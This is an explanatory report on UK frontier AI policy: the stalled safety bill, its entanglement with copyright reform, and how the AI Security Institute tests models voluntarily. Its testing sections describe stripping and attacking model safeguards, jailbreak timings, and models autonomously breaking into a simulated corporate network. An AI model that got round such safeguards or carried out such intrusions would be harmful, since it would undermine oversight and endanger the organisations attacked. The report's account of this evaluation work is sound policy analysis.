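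In the reorganisation, Narayan moved to the Cabinet Office as a minister of state, and Burnham gave him a seat at the cabinet table. The AI Taskforce, led by Lord Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister. A minister who wanted a frontier bill would have had easier access to the prime minister than Kyle or Kendall had from DSIT. But DSIT's officials had already worked on draft legislation, and reorganisations tend to scatter that sort of experience.

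### From "nothing is off the table" to the autumn amendments

The new government at first ruled nothing out on regulation. That was its stated position in September 2026, and Narayan took the same position in his letter to Byrne. He told MPs on 7 September that frontier AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own.

That line was a retreat for Labour, though it would have been a concession from a government that had always opposed a frontier law. In 2024 the party had promised binding rules and left the details open. By September 2026 ministers presented binding rules as one possibility among several.

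At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). His reasons were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities), and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He thought Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence.

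John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from its owners, but it can train lawfully on material it owns or has licensed. Buyers thought Narayan was really describing how difficult and expensive it is to license enough material.

Even if Narayan were right about the law, his argument would miss the purpose of the frontier bill. Nearly all the models that worry ministers are trained abroad but used in Britain, so a rule against building such models in Britain would not cover them.

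On 12 October, Narayan took a softer line in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, adding that the government would not rely on law alone. He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect child workers but the state lacked the means to enforce them until it set up a factory inspectorate in 1833, starting with four inspectors.

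Narayan used the story to argue for expert institutions such as AISI, and it supports his view that a law without inspectors achieves little. But the factory inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce, which AISI's scientists do not, so the comparison supports a frontier bill at least as well as it supports doing without one.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan (2026) said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their technology. He announced no frontier bill, but said ministers were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords, to deal with cyberattacks and loss of control. One possibility was a way to identify and report near misses, meaning incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not.

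On 19 October, a week after the statement, the government proposed an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents, with detailed regulations and an industry consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith complained that the clause had arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments. Ministers could evidently move fast when a suitable bill was already before Parliament and the change was narrow enough to fit it, which makes it harder to blame two years of delay on a shortage of parliamentary time.

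### Burnham's warning and Reynolds's refusal

On 30 November Burnham told the liaison committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI advanced towards systems that could build their successors without human control. This was his starkest assessment of AI so far. Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that the prime minister had spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and that he had asked AISI to publish a letter it had sent him about the growing risks.

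Burnham wanted countries to adopt his four principles together, and he promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. At home, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also confirmed that attackers had used AI tools in a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

The accompanying domestic legislation was very modest and included no frontier AI bill. The government said it would amend the cyber bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. That was a reasonable response to the attack on a government department, but it had little to do with the danger Burnham had just described.

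AISI's letter makes the policy of legislating "wherever necessary" look risky. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, warned that progress could speed up sharply, and that clear evidence of this "may only become available once it is already under way". They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but if they are right, a government that waits for proof before drafting a bill will probably start too late.

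Speaking on the BBC six days after Burnham's appearance, Reynolds rejected a new AI law. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). That is true, but Labour had never claimed that a law would make the risks go away. In 2024 ministers had promised to place requirements on a few developers, which can be worthwhile even if it removes only some of the risk.

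Constantin reports that Reynolds also said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because this would be counter-productive and risk losing access to frontier models. Compulsory testing had been the main element of the short bill in 2024 and of the work reported under Starmer. Reynolds's position is in tension with Burnham's call for independent experts to check how developers manage risks. The two are compatible only if the checks stay voluntary or countries impose them together.

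The Guardian reported the same day that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. The minister and the officials gave nearly the same reason this time, unlike in February 2025, when the government's public explanation for the delay was quite different from the one its unnamed sources gave. This agreement makes it more likely that worries about access drove the decision.

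Most of the reasons reported in 2025 would have expired. Officials can finish a longer bill, ministers can settle a copyright dispute, and American presidents leave office. Reynolds's reason, a fear of losing access, has no obvious end, because Britain will depend on foreign developers for as long as it has no frontier developer of its own. Ministers could use it to rule out a law in 2028 just as easily as in 2026. An international agreement might change that, and Burnham hopes to reach one during the G20 presidency. The next general election is not due until August 2029, so ministers have enough time to pass a frontier law if they want one.

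## What happened when ministers tried to put AI safety and copyright in one bill?

The plan for a frontier bill changed most in June 2025, when Peter Kyle dropped the short version in favour of one that would also settle how AI companies may use copyright works. He did so in the last days of a long dispute with the House of Lords over copyright in songs, books and newspapers, not AI safety. Britain has come no closer to a combined AI law since then.

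### What the copyright dispute was about

To train a model, a developer has to copy enormous collections of text, pictures and music. In Britain, anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. The exception for text and data mining, which means analysing large collections by computer, covers only non-commercial research. Many creators therefore say that companies already break the law when they train commercial models in Britain on unlicensed work, but AI developers deny this.

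The courts have not settled the matter, partly because developers do most of their training abroad. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the British company Stability AI for copying its photographs. Breese reports that Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. Getty lost its remaining copyright case in the High Court in 2025 and took it to the Court of Appeal in late 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

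On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation with four options: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, allow data mining for any purpose, or allow it unless the owner had opted out. Under the last option, an author who did nothing would in effect have given permission. Ministers said they preferred this option, combined with rules making developers disclose what they had trained on, as Pinsent Masons' *‘Workable’ AI copyright solutions lacking amidst UK policy ‘reset’* explains.

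The opt-out had little support. Of about 10,100 people and organisations who answered the online survey, 88% wanted a licence in every case and 3%, or roughly 300, chose the opt-out, according to MLex's *UK AI copyright consultation shows vast majority want licenses in all cases* (2025). Most responses reflected the views of creators and rights holders, and many repeated or built on template letters, so the figures can't be read as an opinion poll. But the opt-out also failed to win over the industry it was meant to attract. Some AI companies and researchers said it would be stricter than the rules in other countries, and the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology firms, said it would not work for small companies.

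The opt-out also had practical problems, which Oliver Ilott, a senior AI official, described to peers in January 2026. If a blogger quotes a novel in a review, nothing in the page's code marks which paragraph belongs to the novelist, so an AI developer cannot tell whether the novelist's opt-out applies to it. If opting out became very easy, everyone might do it, leaving developers with little to train on.

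### The fight over the data bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament during the consultation. It dealt mainly with data protection, digital identity and data sharing, and Kyle told MPs that ministers had never meant it to be about AI or copyright. But Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed amendments that would have required AI companies to comply with British copyright law and to disclose which works they had used and how they had obtained them. Peers accepted the changes over the winter, but the government removed them in a Commons committee in March 2025, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues*.

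She argued that disclosure was necessary because writers cannot sue a company or charge it for a licence if they don't know it copied their books. Ministers accepted this argument in principle but said that the data bill was the wrong place for disclosure rules. They had support from the technology industry. techUK (2025), a trade association, wrote to Kyle to restate its concerns about the amendments, and The Entrepreneurs Network's *Open letter on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) carried a similar appeal from AI founders, investors and academics.

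The bill then went back and forth between the two Houses for five weeks, a process known as ping-pong. In May, peers passed a reworded amendment by 287 votes to 118, according to BCLP's *AI and copyright*. On 22 May the government asked MPs to reject a version that engaged the Commons' financial privilege, its right to the final say on public money. Sir John Whittingdale, a former Conservative culture secretary, found this hard to understand because the amendment said only that ministers "may" act, which did not commit them to any spending.

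Kidron then asked for a draft bill on AI and copyright, to a fixed timetable. Chris Bryant, the data minister, objected on 3 June that he knew of no Act that had required a future bill and prescribed its contents. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*, he said it would be a mistake to legislate on transparency without enforcement, and that he wanted to deal with the subject "in the round". Asked for a date, he said "as soon as possible" and pointed out that other bills also needed parliamentary time.

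On 4 June the minister in the Lords warned peers that they could bring down the entire bill, including its new offences on intimate deepfakes (Hansard, *Commons Reason*, 2025). The risk was real because, under the rule on "double insistence", a bill falls if both Houses stand by their positions and neither offers an alternative. Peers insisted anyway. MPs saved the bill on 10 June by offering government reports instead of a draft bill, and the Lords gave way the next day. By then the Lords had spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, more than a fifth of it on ping-pong between the Houses, according to the chief whip's count in Hansard's *Commons Amendments* (2025).

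Kidron had wanted a duty on AI companies, but the only new duties in the Act were on the government. As Hogan Lovells' *UK Data (Use and Access) Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025) sets out, the settlement gave ministers nine months, until 18 March 2026, to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The report had to include proposals on disclosure, licensing, technical standards and enforcement, including for models built abroad.

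### Why Kyle wanted one large bill

On 7 June, three days after the peers' last refusal and four days before they gave way, the Guardian reported that Kyle was planning a "comprehensive" bill. The timing suggests that he wanted to persuade the peers that a more suitable bill was coming. Kidron was not persuaded, and told the Lords that the government's "comprehensive solution" would take years.

Kyle had already promised comprehensive legislation on copyright in the Commons on 22 May. In Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), he speaks of transparency, licensing and payment for creators, and of making Britain attractive to AI companies. A Labour MP asked him about the promised "AI and IP Bill". The claim that the same bill would also cover safety came from the Guardian's unnamed government sources. Ministers may therefore have added safety to a copyright bill they had just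 promised to angry peers, rather than adding copyright to a safety bill.

Each side could have gained something from a combined bill. Creators would have had a scheduled government bill to amend, instead of relying on whatever bill came along. AI companies might have won a clear right to train in Britain in return for disclosing what they used. Campaigners for frontier regulation would have had the testing duty included in legislation that newspapers, publishers and famous musicians were demanding. Ministers would have needed only one slot in the timetable and one set of negotiations with the companies.

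The two subjects also overlap on training data. In January 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok had created sexual images of women and children without their consent, Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, said there was a growing view that nobody could fully assess such risks without knowing what a model had been trained on. Viscount Colville, another committee member, suggested that a regulator or AISI could hold developers' training data in confidence and tell rights holders whether their work was in it.

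But the overlap is small. AISI doesn't need a list of the novels in a model's training data to test whether the model will help someone break into a computer network. The politics also differed, because a concession to one side in the copyright dispute usually costs the other money, whereas the leading AI companies had already promised to let the state test their models. Kyle combined the two, so a testing requirement that companies had largely accepted came to depend on a copyright requirement they were fighting.

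Adding copyright to the bill also explains why the delay was so long. Ministers had told Parliament that they would analyse some 11,500 responses before proposing any change to copyright law, and the new Act gave them until March 2026 to report, so they could hardly publish a bill with copyright clauses before then. A bill that dealt only with testing would not have needed to wait for the report, and under the earlier plan it might have reached Parliament in the summer of 2025. The combined bill would have to wait for the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, eight weeks after the copyright report was due.

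### What became of the combined bill

Ministers had never formally announced the combined bill, so they never formally withdrew it. Two weeks after the data bill passed, Whittingdale asked when the government would bring forward its AI proposals. Bryant replied that it would do so as soon as it had some, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In November a Lords minister could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). In December Liz Kendall said she expected no overarching bill in the next session. Asked whether the government planned a statutory AI framework covering areas including copyright, Narayan (2026) listed the laws that already applied, in *Artificial Intelligence*.

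Work on copyright continued without the bill. On 13 January 2026 Kendall told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government was having "a genuine reset moment", and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said it had been a mistake to start with a preferred option. They had no workable opt-out to propose. The transcript, *AI and copyright* (2026), also shows Nandy confirming that the government was committed to legislating on transparency, though Kendall still wanted to treat the copyright questions as a package.

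The government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March, the last day the Act allowed. Ministers dropped their preference for the opt-out but did not choose another option. They said there was no consensus, that evidence on how copyright affects AI development was limited, and that they would not reform the law until they were confident the reforms would work. They proposed to develop "best practice" on transparency with the industry and to leave licensing to the market for now. Their firmest legislative proposal was to remove an unusual protection, dating from 1988, for computer-generated works with no human author. *Unfinished works* (2026), from the law firm Lewis Silkin, put the government's "progress" in inverted commas.

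Ministers have decided very little since then. In August 2026 they replied to a petition for a legal duty to disclose training data (Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*) that they were still considering whether government had a role at all. That was a clear step back from Nandy's answer in January. By October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, could not tell which minister was responsible for AI and copyright after Andy Burnham's reorganisation. In her letter (House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *AI and copyright*, 2026), she also asked when the government would begin the consultation it had planned for the summer on digital replicas of people's voices and faces.

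### Did copyright sink the safety rules?

The order of events gives some support to the view that combining the two subjects delayed the safety bill. Seven months after promising a law for 2025, Kyle tied his short bill to the copyright dispute, which the previous government had also failed to resolve and on which ministers later admitted they could find no consensus. When Kendall gave up the overarching bill, there was no longer a separate safety bill to return to. People still seemed to connect the two subjects in early 2026. Engadget's *UK government delays AI copyright rules amid artist outcry*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported both that copyright reform would slip and that nobody now expected an AI bill in the King's Speech.

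Stronger evidence suggests that the safety rules had already stalled. The bill missed its Christmas 2024 deadline when the copyright consultation was barely a week old. In February 2025 Labour sources blamed the next delay on Donald Trump's new administration, not on the creative industries. Ministers ran a full consultation on copyright but never published the one they had promised on frontier safety. If the department had been about to legislate on both, it would probably have consulted on both.

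Events after the merger also suggest that copyright was not the main obstacle. Kendall spoke on 3 December 2025, more than three months before the copyright report was due, so she did not wait to see whether a settlement was possible. Once ministers had put off copyright reform indefinitely, they were free to return to a short bill on testing. If copyright had been the main obstacle, this should have brought the safety bill back. Keir Starmer's government reportedly tried to revive it in 2026, but the work lapsed. Jonathan Reynolds later rejected a frontier law because of the risk of losing access to models, not because of copyright.

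The government got the data bill past the Lords without settling copyright first, and it might have done the same with a short safety bill in the autumn of 2025. But the second time would have been harder, because peers had attached copyright clauses to a bill that did not mention AI and could have amended a bill about AI much more easily. Ministers had also already made their best concession, a promise to report and then act. Kyle may have concluded that any AI bill would become a copyright bill once it reached the Lords.

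The merger probably prolonged a delay that had other causes. It turned a postponement of months into one of at least a year, and gave ministers a reason that few people could object to, because they were waiting for a copyright report that Parliament had ordered. When the combined bill disappeared, ministers still had to deliver that report, but Parliament had set no deadline and required no report on frontier models.

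## How does the AI Security Institute test models without legal powers?

Parliament never required AI companies to submit their models for testing, so AISI tests a frontier model only when its developer agrees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its tests of unreleased models, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. But in September 2026 Anthropic released a powerful model without showing it to AISI first. This broke no law, so ministers could not penalise the company.

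### A research team inside a government department

AISI began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023, with £100 million in funding and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. That November, when Britain hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. He wanted the state to have scientists who could independently check companies' claims about their models.

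The institute has always been a team inside a government department, first DSIT and since July 2026 the Cabinet Office. No Act of Parliament created it, so ministers can rename, move or close it without a parliamentary vote. Its staff can make requests of AI companies but have no special legal authority over them.

AISI does have expertise. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by 2025 the institute employed more than 100 technical staff. That year it advertised research jobs paying up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far less than a frontier company pays for the same skills. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among AISI's main successes.

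The institute put its budget at £66 million a year in 2025. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the institute is the best-funded government body regularly testing frontier models. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that the Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This was in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years.

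The announcement gave no figure for AISI and no period for the spending. At the 2025 rate, £500 million would fund the entire institute for more than seven years, so most of the new money is probably for defending public services. It would be a mistake to treat the £500 million as AISI's budget.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would work on criminal misuse. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that the government had cut bias from the institute's remit.

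Kyle kept the more speculative dangers within the renamed institute's remit. He wrote to Parliament about the institute, citing an international scientific report to support the view that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The change left AISI covering almost exactly the same subjects as the frontier bill, while existing regulators remained responsible for problems such as unfair recruitment software.

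### What happens in a voluntary test

Before AISI can test a model, it needs an understanding with the developer about access. The government has published memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025), but these are statements of intent. The OpenAI memorandum includes a commitment to share technical information about models' capabilities and security risks, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. None of the three memoranda gives AISI a right to see a particular model by a particular date, so a company can withhold its next model without breaching its memorandum. The government has not published the detailed terms of testing, such as how long AISI may keep a model and what it must keep secret.

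The developer then gives AISI access, ideally some weeks before release. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards, so developers sometimes supply a version with the safeguards turned off. They may also let AISI attack the safeguards directly. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had shown AISI unpublished details of the protections on ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI made changes in response.

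Testers usually have little time, because a company wants to start selling a model soon after finishing it and may still be adjusting it while they work. AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. In their joint report, they warned that they had worked for a limited period with finite resources. Testing under those conditions can provide good evidence that a danger exists, but much weaker evidence of safety if it finds nothing.

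AISI's teams check whether a model would give useful help to somebody trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, how well it can break into computer systems, and whether it can carry out long tasks without supervision. They also measure how much effort it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. The simplest tests are sets of questions with known answers. In harder ones, the testers give the model a goal and some software tools and record how far it gets.

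The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet included tests of this harder kind. The British testers found that the model completed 90% of the hacking tasks they rated suitable for a technical non-expert, but only 36% of those rated suitable for a cybersecurity apprentice. Such scores place a model between two levels of human skill. Whether anybody should sell it also depends on who will use it, what safeguards it has and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

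After testing, AISI reports to the developer, preferably early enough for problems to be fixed. It publishes much less than it finds, because some results would help attackers and others contain commercial secrets. In December 2025 it released a *Frontier AI Trends Report* based on tests of more than 30 models. AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its testers took about ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. But AISI pooled its results and did not rank the companies by name, so readers could learn that some safeguards were improving quickly but not which company had the weakest ones, information that customers and regulators would want.

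The developer alone decides whether to release the model, and AISI does not certify models as safe. In their November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

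If AISI finds something alarming, ministers can appeal to the company. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes a general appeal that Kanishka Narayan made in October 2026 but had no power to enforce: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a result from a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks without harming anyone. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, which imitated a small company with weak defences. AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, the hardest of which is called Zero Energy.

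The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the April network and that its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The lack of a planted weakness makes it a more realistic test, because a real company's network has no intended solution for a model to find.

AISI tried three OpenAI models on it, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest, broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

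Twelve runs is a small sample, but the model succeeded in all of them, so its true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78%. At a rate of 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be about 5% (0.78^12).

That figure applies only to Zero Energy under the conditions of the test, which favoured the attacker. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, which was sensible because AISI wanted to measure their ability and safeguards can fail. No security team was watching the network or trying to stop the models. A setup mistake also gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended, which weakens the evidence because an outside attacker would have to gain that access first. Nobody can calculate from these runs how often a member of the public, using the version on sale, could break into a defended company.

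GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but its successors did almost every time. Only eight months earlier, AISI had considered it news that a model could get through a small, poorly defended network.

### What the government can do with a finding

AISI concluded that the Zero Energy result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. That rating has no consequences under British law. It comes from OpenAI's safety framework, whose 2025 version required protections both during development and before release once a model reached the critical level. OpenAI wrote the definition, judges whether its protections are good enough, and can rewrite the framework. AISI's agreement might embarrass OpenAI if the company ignored its own rules, but it doesn't give any official the authority to intervene.

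Findings can still quickly affect potential victims of an attack. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The government had reacted in much the same way in April. After AISI tested Claude Mythos, Narayan called it the most capable model the institute had ever evaluated for cyber capabilities, and the Bank of England and the Treasury arranged talks about the threat to the financial system, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. On 15 April, about a week after Anthropic announced the model, the government cited AISI's result in an *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare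 criminal expertise. Anthropic had voluntarily held the model back from general release.

British law gives the state much more power over the potential victims of an attack than over AI developers. Financial regulators already require banks to keep important services running through serious disruption, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The police can also prosecute somebody who uses a model to break into a network. A regulator could cite an AISI finding when it asks a bank to improve its defences, but no regulator could use the same finding to make OpenAI delay a release.

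Early testing still has considerable value. According to Hansard, a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been among only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, and that this access had helped to identify risks in advance. A few weeks' warning may be enough for a bank or a software company to repair a weakness before attackers find it. However, this benefit depends on early access to the model, which AISI has no power to require.

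### Missed tests in 2024 and 2025

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing their next models, including before release. In 2024, months after AISI's launch, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the MPs urged the next government to name any company that had refused access, in breach of the summit agreement. The agreement had no legal force, so public naming was about the toughest penalty available.

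The early problems were partly practical. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico in 2024 that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". By the end of that year, AISI had published joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so at least some of the difficulties were temporary.

In 2025 a dispute arose over when testing had to happen. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, calling it experimental, but took about three weeks to publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests. In August, 60 MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had been among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5. But it also told Time magazine that AISI had received the model only after the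 March release.

The Seoul commitments did not define a release precisely enough to settle whether Google's experimental version counted as one, and nobody had the authority to interpret them. Google could argue that this version came before the real release. Its critics could reply that the public was already using the model, which is when safety testing starts to matter. The critics had the stronger argument, because labelling a model experimental does not change what it can do when the public uses it. A testing law would face the same problem of definition, but a court or regulator could then give an answer that bound the company.

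### The release of Mythos 5.1

At the start of September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Only selected organisations could use it, through what the company calls "trusted access programs" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). American organisations vetted the model, but AISI did not. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

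The omission mattered more because of the model's purpose. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are among the dangers that AISI was specifically meant to study, and its test of the earlier Mythos model had led to the government's warnings in April. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week Mythos 5.1 was released. British law treated the company that took part in testing the same as the one that didn't.

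Anthropic wrote in a blog post about the new model that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to give more organisations access, including some abroad, as quickly as possible. The post does not make clear why a government tester with years of experience of Anthropic's models could not examine it first.

American policy may partly explain why Anthropic left AISI out. Over the summer, the Trump administration had banned exports of the previous generation of the model after officials raised concerns that users could bypass its safeguards, though it later restored access. The ban gave Anthropic good reason to be careful about giving an even stronger model to a foreign government. Anthropic's statement does not make clear whether American officials had forbidden it to share the model with AISI or it chose not to. If they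 had forbidden it, a British testing duty would have conflicted with the American order.

Anthropic probably did not break its own promises either. In the Seoul commitments, developers said they would consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and listed their home governments among the possible evaluators. Anthropic's is the United States government. If Labour had put those words into law unchanged, Anthropic could probably have complied by using American testers alone. The separate testing duty in the short bill of 2024 would have been stronger, but if it applied only to models on sale in Britain, it might have missed Mythos 5.1, which had no British customers at first. People in Britain could still have been harmed if somebody stole or misused the model.

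*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites the Financial Times' sources, who said the decision worried people in Whitehall and at AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that the testing of frontier models would be left to Washington alone. The government's public response was much milder. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Anthropic faced no fine, order or formal reprimand, because no law provided for one. Narayan did not mention the release when he wrote to Liam Byrne about AI regulation two weeks later.

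*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports on 25 September that AISI would not get new models from either company. The White House had asked them to wait until American officials had checked the models. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan reports.

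On 3 December the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore returned to ministers' usual description of the system, telling MPs in a written answer that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). This fairly describes what AISI usually does, but it omits the exception three months earlier, and a reader could easily assume that testing is guaranteed when it depends on a working relationship with developers.

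### What Parliament could find out

Byrne's select committee, which might seem the natural place to ask why a test did not happen, was already struggling to get a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had left a July request unconfirmed until that week. It had then offered the committee's staff a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", and asked de Zoete for an answer by 15 September.

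The letter does not concern Mythos 5.1, and the committee had asked for the meeting before that model came out, so the delay is not evidence that AISI was hiding the episode. But it does show a weakness in how Britain oversees the institute. MPs depend on AISI's cooperation because no statute defines its duties or requires it to report to Parliament. AISI depends on the companies' cooperation in much the same way.

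AISI eventually gave evidence to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October, at the same hearing as the developers. According to the committee, MPs asked the developers how they worked with the institute.

Byrne had less success in getting documents. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had used internal data from Anthropic to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic then removed confidential passages from the published report. On 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to give MPs the full version. White wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR's main finding, which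 was public, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had managed between March 2024 and October 2025.

Byrne replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), he argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent the company from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne was right about the distinction, since governments and companies regularly share secrets under confidentiality rules. A select committee can formally demand papers, but the Commons has no practical way to punish a refusal, especially by a company that keeps its records in California.

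### The case for keeping tests voluntary

One argument for voluntary testing is that companies are more candid with testers who cannot punish them. A legal duty gives them more reason to involve lawyers and disclose only what the statute requires, and it is hard to write a law that makes engineers volunteer their most useful knowledge. The ChatGPT Agent tests support this argument. OpenAI gave AISI much more than access to a finished product, and received a list of faults it could fix.

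Voluntary tests can also change quickly. AISI built Zero Energy, a harder range, within eight months of a model's success on its easier one. If the tests had been written into regulations, officials might have needed a consultation and a vote in Parliament to replace one that had become too easy. This is a good reason to keep the content of tests out of legislation, but a much weaker objection to a law that only requires a company to provide the model.

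The argument that legal powers could make it harder for AISI to recruit is harder to assess, because it is untested. Some researchers may prefer finding faults to enforcing rules, and AISI already pays less than they could earn at a frontier company. But legal powers might attract other researchers who want their findings to have consequences.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee shares the concern about staff, but it answers the wider case by arguing that cooperation guarantees neither access nor action. The release of Mythos 5.1 supports the point about access. Companies also tend to be least cooperative when testing matters most, because they have the strongest reasons to avoid testers when they are in a hurry, suspect a problem or are under pressure from another government. AISI's good record with willing companies is therefore weak evidence of how the system would work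 if a company refused to cooperate.

In other fields, investigators can have legal powers and still get candid answers. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can enter premises, seize evidence and require people to answer questions. Its job is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and the law restricts the release of what witnesses tell it. Pilots and manufacturers can therefore be fairly open with its investigators. Parliament could give AISI a similar right to examine models and strictly limit what it passes to anybody who could fine the company. Stricter limits would require a separate regulator to gather more of its own evidence.

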